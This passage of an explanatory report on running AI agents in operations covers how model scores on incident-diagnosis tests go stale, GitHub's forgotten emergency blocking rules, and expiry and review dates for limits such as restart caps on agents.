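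Measurements should be repeated when the model changes. In May, Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) found that leading models scored below 50 per cent on diagnosing Kubernetes incidents. By October, Cognition reported that two models had scored 100 per cent on its 17 faults. The tests differ, so the gap does not measure progress, but a p measured in spring was probably out of date by autumn. A newer model can also score lower, as GPT-6.1 Sol did on Cognition's faults, with 94 per cent against GPT-6 Astra's 100.

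### Limits that outlive their purpose

A limit can also become wrong when conditions change. GitHub's *When protections outlive their purpose* describes how this happened to emergency rules that its engineers had added during past attacks. The rules blocked requests resembling the attackers' traffic. Some of them stayed in place after the attacks ended and began to block ordinary visitors, who saw the error "too many requests" after following a single link.

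The rules blocked every request that matched both a technical fingerprint and a suspicious pattern of use. Only 0.5 to 0.9 per cent of the requests that matched the fingerprint also matched the pattern. Wrongly blocked requests made up 0.003 to 0.004 per cent of total traffic. On a service with ten million requests a month, that would be 300 to 400 failures, a small fraction of an error budget of 10,000, so an alarm on the overall error rate would not go off. GitHub found out about the wrongly blocked requests because users complained on social media.

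Finding the rules was also slow, because several layers of GitHub's infrastructure can block a request and each logs in a different format. Engineers had to trace the complaints through the logs of one layer after another until they reached the rules responsible. GitHub now plans to treat every emergency rule as temporary unless somebody documents a decision to keep it. It also wants to review such rules after each incident and make it easier to see which layer blocked a request.

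AWS also left throttles on after EC2 had recovered in October 2025, but its engineers were watching them and lifted them within hours. The risk comes from forgotten limits. Suppose engineers restrict an agent to one restart an hour during an incident and forget to lift the limit afterward. The service may run well for months, until a fault requires five restarts within an hour and the gateway blocks four of them. If the error message does not include the limit, its owner and the reason for it, the engineer on duty has to trace it as GitHub's engineers did, but during an outage.

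An expiry date prevents this only if the operator decides what happens on that date. When a temporary limit expires, the normal one should return. If a capacity floor expired after 90 days, the pool would lose its protection without anyone choosing to remove it. A permanent limit therefore needs a review date, and should stay in force until somebody has reviewed it.

Expiry matters even more for limits that engineers loosen in a crisis. A limit that is too strict eventually blocks something, and somebody complains. But if engineers raise a cap from five restarts to 50 during an emergency, they have no prompt to lower it until an agent makes a sixth wrong restart, which the old cap would have blocked. The gateway should restore the old cap automatically after a few hours and require an engineer to ask again if the emergency is not over.
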